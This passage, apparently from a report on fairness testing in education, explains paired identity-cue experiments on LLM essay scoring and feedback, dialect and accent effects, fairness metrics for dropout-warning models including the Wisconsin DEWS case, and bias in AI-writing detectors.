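Scores from XLNet and GPT-4o shifted in opposite directions on essays from the same collection. XLNet was trained on thousands of PERSUADE scores, while GPT-4o had only the scoring guide and used a narrower range of scores. The student groups also differ, even when they share a label. A report might use "Asian" for both an American teenager of Korean descent and a TOEFL candidate in Seoul, though the two may have little in common as writers.

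Changing a chatbot's prompt can matter as much as changing the model. When Huang and Wilson added a role and scored examples to their instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's QWK rose from 0.30 to 0.69. They tested for bias only with the improved prompt, so their results don't show how the chatbots would treat English learners if a teacher typed a simpler request. Newer versions have also replaced all three chatbots they tested.

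Scoring error can vary by essay topic even when the model and prompt stay the same. In Yang and colleagues' regressions, GPT-4o's baseline error ranged from about zero on community service to more than a point on distance learning, the topic with by far the most non-native writers. Pooling the topics could therefore make a difference between topics look like an effect of being a non-native writer. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of nine scoring methods, in which models built for a single topic were more biased by students' economic background than models meant to work across topics.

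Definitions of student groups also vary. Guo and colleagues counted former English learners whom schools had reclassified as fluent among the other students. If a district counted them as English learners instead, that group would include more high scorers, and the gap between groups would be different even with the same model and responses.

Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Schaller and others trained models on essays by German secondary pupils of either higher or lower cognitive ability. The models showed no bias, but they were much less accurate for pupils unlike those in their training sample.

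## Changing the cue to identity while keeping the work the same

Yang and colleagues' results did not show whether GPT-4o was reacting to writers' language background or to the writing itself. An identity-cue experiment can separate the two. The tester gives a model several versions of the same work that differ only in a signal of who the student is, such as a name, and compares the scores. Social scientists have long used this method on people, for example by sending employers identical CVs under different names. In the "matched guise" experiments of the 1960s, listeners rated one speaker saying the same phrase in different accents.

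### How the experiment works

The basic version has five steps:

1. Choose real responses that cover the topics and score levels of the test.
2. Make versions of each response that differ in one cue. The cue can be explicit, such as a sentence telling the model that the student is Black, or implicit, such as a name or a dialect. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) describes both kinds of test on 600 essays. In one, the researchers swapped gendered words within the essays, using a list of 192 pairs. In the other, they left the essays alone and stated the author's gender in the prompt.
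3. Have the model score each version several times, in random order and in a new session each time.
4. For each response, average the scores for each version and subtract one average from the other.
5. Test whether the mean of these differences could be zero, and report it in score points with a confidence interval.

The design needs no human scores, so random error and shared bias among raters cannot distort the result. It also needs no demographic records, because the tester assigns the identities. Only the cue differs between versions, so any difference in the results beyond chance is an effect of the cue, which a comparison of real groups cannot establish no matter how many students it includes.

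Pairing also makes the test more precise. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the scores for two versions of an essay correlate at 0.95. The differences within pairs then have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or 0.32, and 100 essays give a 95% margin of ±0.06. Comparing two groups of 100 students each would give a margin of ±0.20, on the assumptions used earlier for comparing machine and human scores.

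### Telling the cue's effect from noise

A chatbot can give the same essay an 82 on one run and a 78 on the next, so a single pair of scores shows nothing. Running each version many times reduces this noise, but it does not reveal whether the cue would have the same effect on a different essay. If the cue's effect varies between essays with a standard deviation of σ_c, and repeated scores of one version vary with a standard deviation of σ_r, then with n essays and R runs per version the standard error of the average effect is

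√[(σ_c² + 2σ_r²/R) / n]

Suppose the cue's effect varies across essays with a standard deviation (σ_c) of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and repeated scores of the same text vary with a standard deviation (σ_r) of 4. The tester can collect 100 scores. Scoring each version of one essay 50 times gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the average effect, while scoring each version of 50 essays once gives 0.8. Adding essays nearly always reduces the error more than adding runs.

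The tester also needs a neutral edit for comparison, because almost any edit to a prompt can change a score. If replacing "Emily" with "Anna" shifts scores as much as replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha", race is probably not the cause.

An experiment by Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, shows why these precautions matter. They wrote a short passage in which a seventh-grader describes preparing to learn, and changed one word so that the student listened to either classical or rap music. Five models scored each version 50 times on a 100-point scale and wrote feedback. The table shows the average score for the classical version minus the average score for the rap version.

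| Model | Score | Reading level of feedback (school grades) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.20 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | +1.74* | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | +1.20 | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus | +0.12 | +0.91*** |
| Gemini | +0.41 | −0.43 |

One asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05, and three mark a p-value below 0.001. All five models scored the classical version higher, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if each model were equally likely to score either version higher. Only one score difference was significant. Claude's simpler feedback for the rap listener is the clearest result. Mishra and colleagues say that every model's feedback followed this pattern, but their figures for Gemini show the opposite.

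These results all come from one passage, so they are weak evidence about other essays. The music was also part of the passage's content, and a reader might think classical music is better preparation for study, whoever is listening. Readers asked whether the experiment had shown racism or a more general bias, and Mishra's follow-up post, *Racist or just biased?* (2024), took up the question. Using several unrelated cues to the same identity would help answer it, because the cues are unlikely to share associations beyond the identity itself.

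### Telling the model about the student

Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024), in *Implicit bias in large language models*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the student. Scores were higher when the prompt mentioned race than when it gave no description, but they did not differ significantly between students described as Black and as White. They did differ significantly when the descriptions only hinted at race. According to Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, the large gaps were between students described as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools.

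Warr and colleagues interpret this as implicit racial prejudice. Income and school type are correlated with race in the United States, but a model that favoured wealthy students of every race would produce the same gaps. That would still be unfair to poorer students, but the fault would need a different description and further tests that vary race and income independently.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that language models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show implicit biases. A test that only states identity, such as by adding "the student is Black" to a prompt, may therefore miss bias that appears when identity is implied.

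Warr and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was more likely to show bias when the descriptions changed within a single chat. Separate sessions make for a cleaner experiment because they keep one student's description from affecting the next student's score. But a teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat creates the conditions in which bias was more likely, so it makes sense to test that arrangement too.

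The 2026 conference study *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* used far more writing, with texts by 652 adolescents. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored the texts out of 100 in four conditions: the text alone, with the writer's demographic details, with a rubric (written scoring criteria), and with both. Adding the details raised scores by 2.22 points on average, and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.04. With both, scores did not differ significantly from scores for the text alone.

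Small average changes can hide larger changes in individual students' scores. The two models' scores correlated at 0.76 when the models had only the rubric, but at 0.38 when they also had the demographic details. Adding those details apparently raised or lowered different students' scores in each model, although the averages hardly changed.

### Do newer models over-correct?

The conference study suggests that newer models may have begun to inflate marginalised students' scores to seem fair. Its results for individual groups do not fit this well. Adding demographic details raised White students' scores by 1.73 points and Hispanic students' by 1.75, while the changes for Black and Asian students were not significant. That looks more like general leniency towards any student who comes with a description. The study also gave each text only its own writer's details, partly simulated, so no text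 appeared under two different races. It can therefore show the effect of adding a profile, but not the effect of changing the race in that profile from White to Black.

Baldwin (2025) ran a more direct test in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose which of two students deserved a maths award. The two students always had the same total score on the same 20 questions but got different ones right. Baldwin signalled race only through first names, because GPT-3.5 was less likely to choose a student when the prompt stated race. Each set of answers appeared under both names and in both positions, making 2,000 prompts for each model.

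When GPT-3.5 made a choice, it chose the student with the typically Black name 66.5% of the time. GPT-4 did so 51.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. But GPT-4 made a choice in only 567 of the 2,000 prompts, so the 95% interval for its rate is about 47% to 55%. We also can't infer from this result what GPT-4 would do if a school's software forced it to choose every time.

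The older of Baldwin's two models therefore showed a stronger preference for Black students. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* reports that, in hiring, models rated women and people of colour above White men with identical qualifications. Yet models can favour a group when the prompt names it and penalise the way its members write. Gupta's *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases* reports a study in which models tended to praise Black people but judged users of African American English harshly.

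There is good evidence that some models favour minority students on some tasks, but not that newer models do so in general. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. The simplest protection against either kind of bias is to leave demographic details out of any prompt that asks for a score. This removes explicit cues but not those in the student's writing.

### Writing style

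In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether writing style affects scores even when models are told to ignore it. They wrote good answers to 20 maths questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions, then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models scored every version from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the rewritten essays lost.

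| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

All six penalties were significant. The only significant difference among the 12 comparisons in maths and programming was Qwen's 0.40-point penalty for non-native phrasing in maths. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that style matters more where grading is more subjective, and that instructions to ignore style are not enough.

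The penalties were also very consistent. For Llama's scores on informal essays, the researchers report a Cohen's d of 4.25, which is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. Since the scores were whole numbers, this implies that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points.

The contrast between subjects may have another cause. Rewriting "subtract 5 from both sides" in slang leaves the mathematics intact, but an argument rewritten in slang may lose a qualification or a link between two claims. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) points out that in school assessments, small differences in wording or even punctuation can change the score a response deserves. Jadhav and colleagues assigned one human score to each question, not to each version, so their data cannot rule out some real loss of quality. Such a loss could more easily explain a drop of 0.30 than a two-point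 drop on nearly every essay.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that was much less sensitive to poor spelling. It scores short answers about workplace and study dilemmas from 1 to 5 for skills such as collaboration. GPT-5 models identify relevant behaviour in each answer, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a regression trained on human ratings turns these features into a score. To test the effect of spelling, the researchers changed, deleted or inserted random characters in 545 answers.

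| Characters altered | Average score | Cohen's d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| 5% | 3.06 | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) |
| 20% | 3.08 | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |
| 35% | 2.80 | −0.25 (−0.34 to −0.17) |
| 40% | 2.24 | −0.70 (−0.79 to −0.60) |
| 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 (−1.40 to −1.17) |

Scores barely fell until the text was close to unreadable. The researchers also had a language model rewrite answers at higher or lower reading levels, and they report that the system was generally robust to these changes in vocabulary and sentence structure. Memorised phrases could raise scores slightly. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised them by 0.17 points.

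These values of d are not comparable with those from Jadhav's study. Walsh and Ivan's figures are consistent with dividing by the spread of the scores rather than the spread of the differences, so a d of 4.25 does not mean an effect 17 times as large as a d of 0.25. Effects expressed in score points are easier to interpret.

Walsh and Ivan's result may be partly due to newer models and to a design that scores only named behaviours. It is also weaker evidence about identity than about typing, because random characters do not suggest any particular kind of student. The errors of an Arabic speaker or a student with dyslexia, however, follow patterns that a model could have learned to associate with poor work.

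### Dialect and accent

Dialect is harder to vary than a name because it changes the words themselves. Researchers often produce it artificially, by applying rules to Standard American English or asking a language model to translate. According to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), this understates the effects of real dialect, so a model that passes a test on translated text may still mishandle text from real speakers. Using real African American English, the study found that five of six models preferred a Standard American continuation to an equally valid one in the speaker's dialect.

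A penalty for African American English may reflect race or the dialect's low prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to distinguish the two. They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and had ten open-weight models judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Switching between the two Nigerian varieties changes the prestige of the language without necessarily changing the writer's presumed race. A tester could make the same four-way comparison with short science answers.

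Dialect can also affect the help a student gets. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered questions less accurately when the questions were in African American English. A tutor with this fault would give more wrong answers to students who use African American English, even if it never graded their work.

With speech, a tester can keep the script fixed and change only the voice. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared speech models' replies to the same words spoken in six accents. LFM2-Audio's replies were rated most helpful for southern British speech and least helpful for Eastern European speech, with average ratings 0.59 points apart. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. The replies were almost equally polite across accents, so a tester who checked only for rudeness would have missed the difference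 in helpfulness.

That result depends partly on the measure. In head-to-head comparisons, replies to the Eastern European accent lost to replies to every other accent. But when a language model picked the best and worst replies from a set, no accent's results differed significantly from those for mainstream American English.

Most such experiments use synthetic voices, which may give different results from real ones. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) checked this by cloning the voices of three real people, with American, British and Indian accents, and using the clones to read 400 test questions aloud. The pattern of bias closely matched that for the synthetic voices. Changing the speed of the speech had a larger effect than changing its volume, so testers who compare accents have to keep the speed the same. They also need several speakers for each accent, because with only one they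 cannot separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual voice.

### Feedback that changes with the student's profile

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) applied the paired design to comments on drafts. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders from the PERSUADE collection. They submitted each essay with no description of the student, with a description such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino", and in most cases with a contrasting one such as "The student is White".

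The researchers then looked for words that were more common under one description than another. When the prompt called the writer an English language learner, the models wrote more about spelling, verbs and vocabulary and less about evidence, claims and counterarguments. Comments for students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian or female contained more praise and less criticism than comments for students described as White or male. GPT-4o once advised a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

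To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of each description and calculated their share of all the words in the feedback, leaving out common words and words specific to the essay topic.

| Description | Share with no description | Increase with description (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
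| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |

These increases are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers picked words that were more common in the feedback and then measured the increases in that same feedback. They could avoid this by choosing the words from feedback on half the essays and counting them in feedback on the other half. The word lists for race and gender also depended on the topic, with only 24% to 38% of words shared between the two essay questions. The general themes were similar across topics and models.

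The prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which encourages a model to use any information it has about the student. A human teacher might also give a language learner more help with verbs. The result is troubling because the essays were identical. A student whose argument lacked evidence needed to be told so under either label, but the label made that comment less likely. The study did not measure whether students learned less as a result.

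Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. This is somewhat reassuring for teachers who paste in essays with a name at the top, but Phalen told Education Week (2026) that AI tools may also have access to students' background characteristics through the learning-management systems they connect to. According to The Hechinger Report, the patterns became evident only across hundreds of essays, so a teacher who reads one comment at a time is unlikely to notice them.

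Explanations can change with the profile too. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to students with different stated backgrounds in India and the United States. All four gave more complex explanations to students from high-income families. On a set of Indian entrance-exam problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations were 0.43 school grades harder to read for high-income students than for low-income ones. Race, caste and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. A stated disability usually led to simpler explanations, but GPT-OSS-20B gave disabled students more complex ones.

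Some students would learn more from a simpler explanation. But family income is a poor guide to who needs one, and a tutoring tool could use the student's previous answers instead.

### When style or pronunciation should count

Some changes to a response also change the qualities the test is meant to measure. Many writing tests give credit for grammar and a formal tone. *Content vs. Form* (2026), which uses language models to restyle essays, starts from the fact that writing scores reflect both what students say and how they say it. A lower score for slang may be correct on such a test, whereas the collaboration test that Walsh and Ivan studied gives no weight to style.

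The quantity to test is the penalty beyond what the rubric justifies. If M₁ and M₂ are the machine scores for the original and altered versions, and T₁ and T₂ are their true scores, then

excess penalty = (M₁ − M₂) − (T₁ − T₂)

If the rubric gives no weight to the feature and the change leaves the content intact, T₁ equals T₂ and the tester needs no human scores. Otherwise, human raters have to score both versions without seeing them side by side. Suppose a model takes 1.35 points off essays with non-native phrasing, while trained raters using a rubric that includes language take off 0.80. The model's excess penalty is then 0.55 points. Relying on human scores removes one of the design's main advantages, because any prejudice the raters share against such phrasing is included in the 0.80.

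The same reasoning applies to speech. A test of spoken English may take marks off for pronunciation that makes words hard to understand, but under a rubric based on intelligibility, an accent that listeners follow easily should not lower the score. In an oral science exam, neither pronunciation nor accent should affect the score unless the examiner cannot tell what the student said.

### Passing the test and misreading real students

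An assigned name is a poor substitute for a real student, and it can signal things the tester did not intend. Baldwin took the names from mortgage applications, and the White names included Linda and Susan, which GPT-4 associated with the mid-twentieth century. These names may therefore suggest an older generation as well as a race. Using many names per group, matched for age and social class, reduces the problem.

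A model that fails a name test can be harmless in practice if the school removes names before scoring. A model that passes but still favours one group is a more serious problem. The letter-pair model that Johnson and McCaffrey built for a reading test had no access to names or backgrounds, so it would have passed any test that changed only those. It still favoured Asian pupils on one question because of how they tended to word their answers.

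## Testing models that flag students

Changing a student's name reveals little about a dropout model, because the model works from years of attendance and grades. Testers can instead count the mistakes in each student group, since each flag is either right or wrong, though they may have to wait years to see who graduates. They can also count mistakes by group for detectors that flag essays as AI-written.

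### Counting right and wrong flags

Take an invented group of 1,000 students, 400 of whom go on to drop out.

| | Dropped out | Graduated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 480 |

Testers calculate three rates from such a table and make a further check on the risk estimates behind it:

- The true positive rate is the share of dropouts whom the model flagged, here 320 of 400, or 80%.
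- The false positive rate is the share of graduates whom the model flagged, here 120 of 600, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flags that were right, here 320 of 440, or 73%.
- Calibration is the match between estimated risks and outcomes. If a model is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 students with an estimated risk of 30% will drop out.

People use "false alarm rate" for both the share of graduates who were flagged (20% in this group) and the share of flagged students who graduated (27%).

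For a yes-or-no model, separation means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group. Machine-learning researchers call this equalized odds. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. Some accounts wrongly define it as equal false positive rates, which is called predictive equality. The two are easy to confuse because switching which outcome counts as "positive" turns one into the other. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) treats earning a degree as the positive outcome. Its "false positives" are therefore students who were predicted to succeed but did not finish, and a college looking for students to help would call them misses.

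Sufficiency requires the dropout rate among flagged students to be the same in every group, and the rate among unflagged students to be the same in every group. Risk estimates satisfy sufficiency if they are calibrated within each group.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Now suppose the same model, with the same true and false positive rates, flags students in a second group of 1,000, where only 10% drop out.

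| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students who drop out | 400 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 80 |
| False flags | 120 | 180 |
| Precision | 73% | 31% |
| Dropout rate among unflagged students | 14% | 3% |

The model satisfies separation because it flags four fifths of dropouts and one fifth of graduates in both groups. However, 73% of the students it flags in one group drop out, compared with 31% in the other. The second group has nine graduates for every dropout, so the model flags more graduates than dropouts there.

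If p is the dropout rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the odds that a flagged student will drop out are

p/(1 − p) × T/F

When the true positive rate (T) and false positive rate (F) are the same in both groups, the odds that a flagged student will drop out differ between the groups by the same factor as the overall odds of dropping out, which here is six. To raise precision in the second group to 73% while still catching 80% of its dropouts, the developer would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 3.3%. A graduate from the first group would then be six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a graduate from the second.

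A model can't satisfy both separation and sufficiency when the groups' outcome rates differ, unless it is always right or always wrong. A model that makes no false flags but misses some dropouts has 100% precision in every group, yet its unflagged students still drop out at different rates. The conflict is mild when outcome rates are close. With dropout rates of 12% and 10%, the example model's precision would be 35% and 31%.

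A developer who needs only one error rate to match across groups can sometimes achieve this while keeping the model calibrated. Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Early Dropout*, predicted university dropout from data available at enrolment and reduced the gaps in false positive rates without affecting calibration. They used a generalised false positive rate, which is the average estimated risk among students who do not drop out. In a calibrated model, that average cannot exceed the group's dropout rate, so in the second invented group it can be at most 10%. If it were 25% in the first group, the developer could close the gap and keep the model calibrated only by making better predictions for the first group.

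### When a flag brings help and when it brings a penalty

The harm from each kind of error depends on what happens to flagged students. If a flag leads to tutoring, errors mostly harm the students who drop out without being flagged, while a false flag mostly wastes the tutor's time, so a tester should give most weight to the true positive rate. If a flag leads to a misconduct hearing, errors mostly harm the students who are wrongly flagged, and the false positive rate should get the most weight. When a school has fewer places than flagged students, it also matters whether students with the same real risk get the same estimate, because the school will probably give places to those with the highest estimates first.

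Gándara and colleagues' results show how the same model can disadvantage different groups depending on how it is used. They used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 to predict which of those who attended four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. The 27 predictors included grades, family background and features of the student's school. The table gives the results for a random forest, one of their four types of model. Its last column can be calculated from the other three.

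| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to fail, among those who earned one | Predicted to succeed, among those who did not | Predictions of failure that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 63% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 53% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 66% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 74% |

If a college used these predictions to decide whom to admit, it would turn away 19% of the Black students who would have graduated, compared with 12% of the White students. If it used them to decide whom to help, it would overlook 33% of the Black students who needed help, compared with 65% of the White students.

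Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate at predicting success for Black and Hispanic students. That is true of students who succeeded, but the table implies an overall accuracy of about 75% for Black students and 73% for White students. Compared with White students, Black students were more often wrongly predicted to fail, which would hurt an applicant, and less often wrongly predicted to succeed, which would hurt a student who needed support.

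The researchers tried four bias-reduction techniques, and none eliminated the disparities. Leaving race out of the model may not help much either. The researchers cite a 2021 study by Yu and others, which found that racial disparities in dropout predictions largely persisted whether or not the model used race.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race and family income, to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. DEWS labelled pupils high-risk if their estimated chance was below 78.5%, even after an allowance for error. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to see who graduated.

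The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues similarly found that just under 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time. Even a useful flag will often be wrong when the outcome it predicts is rare. Only about 10% of all pupils failed to graduate on time, so those labelled high-risk had roughly three times the average risk.

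The racial gap is harder to interpret. The Markup reports that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, DEWS estimated White pupils' chance of graduating at about 35% and non-White pupils' at about 60%. It exaggerated the risk for both groups, but more for White pupils. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils with the same real risk. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar pattern for pupils with disabilities and those from low-income families.

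Both findings can be true if The Markup's gap is in the false positive rate. The Markup reports on-time graduation rates of 94% for White students and 71% for Black students. Suppose a model flags 5% of White students, a quarter of them correctly, and 35% of Black students, 35% of them correctly. Its flags are more often right for Black students, but it wrongly flags 32% of the Black students who graduate on time, compared with 4% of the White students who do. The college predictions show the same combination in real data.

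Correcting the ranking of pupils by risk would have produced even more false alarms for non-White pupils. Wisconsin would have had to move them up the list relative to White pupils, so more of those who were going to graduate would have been labelled high-risk. Whether that was acceptable depended on what schools did with the label. The state meant it to bring extra support, but middle schools in Racine once used it to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. Students told The Markup that the labels were stigmatising and discouraging, so even a label meant to bring help could do some harm.

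Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped. Pupils just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same estimated risk but different labels, so a jump in graduation at the cutoff would be an effect of the label. The researchers compared 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the cutoff. They estimated that labeling pupils high risk rather than moderate risk raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The Markup, working from findings shared before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation for high-risk students. That claim is too strong, because the interval includes both no effect and a large benefit. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far below the cutoff, who had the highest risk.

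Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions at all. They built one model from both individual and school-level data and another from school and district data alone, then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk of not graduating. Of the pupils the full model chose, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those the school-level model chose. The researchers argue that help which raised every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 points would do equally well with either list. That assumes the help benefits every pupil equally. If it worked only for pupils who would otherwise not graduate, the full model's list would be about 22% more useful, because it contains that many more of them. The school-level model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools.

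Wisconsin DPI, the state's education department, stopped giving districts DEWS data on 12 October 2023. It described this as a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of schools and students.

### Comparing groups at every cutoff

True and false positive rates depend on the cutoff, and schools may choose different cutoffs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen graduate. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. DEWS had an AUC of 0.80.

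Two groups can have the same AUC but differently shaped curves. In this invented example, straight lines join the points.

| False positive rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, first group | 0% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| True positive rate, second group | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Both AUCs are 0.70. But if a school can accept a false positive rate of only 20%, the model will find 60% of the dropouts in the first group and 40% in the second. To detect such differences, Gardner and others proposed ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area, in 2019:

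ABROCA = ∫ |T₁(F) − T₂(F)| dF

T₁(F) and T₂(F) are the two groups' true positive rates at false positive rate F, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the curves cross, and the two areas between them are 0.033 each, so ABROCA is 0.067 while the difference in AUC is zero.

Because ABROCA ignores the direction of each gap, chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated models that were equally good for both groups, with a true AUC of 0.8 in each. With 100 students in the test set, the median ABROCA was 0.08, higher than in the example above. It was 0.04 with 500 students and 0.03 with 1,000. The distribution also had a long tail of high values, and was more skewed when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was much rarer. An ABROCA of 0.08 from a small test set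 may therefore be due to chance alone.

In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) found that ABROCA follows no standard distribution and proposed a randomization test. The tester shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a larger value than the real data. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles do, the difference between groups is statistically significant.

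The test avoids many false findings but needs a lot of data. With 1,000 students split equally between two groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when the true AUCs were at least 0.10 apart. A difference of 0.05 required well over 2,000 students. When 90% of students belonged to one group or had the same outcome, the chance of detection remained low even with 2,000 students and a difference of 0.10. Dropout data are often this unbalanced. If a tenth of 2,000 students belong to a minority and a tenth of those drop out, the tester has only 20 minority dropouts from which to draw a curve.

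ABROCA has another limitation that more data cannot fix. It compares groups at the same false positive rate, whereas a school usually applies the same cutoff to everyone. Suppose a model added ten points to the estimated risk of every student in one group. The students' order within the group would stay the same, and so would the ROC curve and ABROCA. But the school would wrongly flag more students in that group who go on to graduate. Testers therefore also need to report each group's error rates at the cutoff the school will use.

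### Measures that do not use outcomes

The Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD), which Verger and others introduced in 2023, compares the predictions themselves between two groups of students. The tester divides the range of predicted probabilities into narrow intervals, finds the share of each group that falls in each interval, and adds up the absolute differences between the shares. The result runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap.

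MADD measures independence, which Borchers and Baker call demographic parity, so it can be higher for a perfect model than for one that makes errors. In the earlier example, the model flagged 44% of the first group and 26% of the second. Treating "flagged" and "not flagged" as the two intervals gives a MADD of 0.18 + 0.18, or 0.36. A perfect model would flag 40% and 10%, giving a MADD of 0.60. MADD is useful for describing how differently a model treats two groups, but a high value is not evidence of error.

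Differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) adapts methods for finding biased test questions. The tester chooses a "fair" variable that ought to determine the decision, such as earlier grades, and checks whether students with the same value get different decisions depending on their group. The Mantel-Haenszel method works as it does for test questions, with a flag in place of a wrong answer. DAF is uniform if the gap between groups is the same at every level of the fair variable and non-uniform if it varies. Researchers have applied DAF to decisions about which students should repeat a school year.

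Unlike ABROCA, DAF can be used before anyone has graduated or dropped out, which makes it practical for checking a new model. Its weakness is that the result depends on the tester's choice of fair variable. If pupils in one group miss more school because their buses are unreliable, matching on attendance will treat the effect of the buses as a legitimate reason for a flag, while matching only on grades would count it as bias.

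### Detectors of AI-written text

Testers may never learn whether an AI-writing detector was right to flag an essay, because only the student may know who wrote it. They can instead test the detector on texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and count every flag as false.

Concern about language background dates from a 2023 study of seven detectors by Liang and others. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged a large share of TOEFL essays by Chinese students, with one flagging nearly 98% of them, but rarely flagged native speakers' texts. The suspected cause was low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the next word. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact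 on Writing* (2025) describes a test of this explanation. False flags fell significantly when ChatGPT enriched the word choice in the TOEFL essays, and flags rose when it simplified the word choice in essays by American eighth-graders.

The 2023 study was small, and its two groups differed in more than language, since one was taking an English test and the other was in an American middle school. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues that researchers who look for unfairness only in writers' characteristics can overlook the conditions in which people write. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, responded to the study with its own figures. It reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

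Newer tests still find a gap in most detectors, but it is usually much smaller. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on student essays and compared the results by gender, race, English-learner status and family income. Their employer, Pindrop, says most of the detectors flagged English learners' essays more often than native speakers', though usually not by much. Other gaps varied widely between detectors, and no detector was uniformly fair or unfair.

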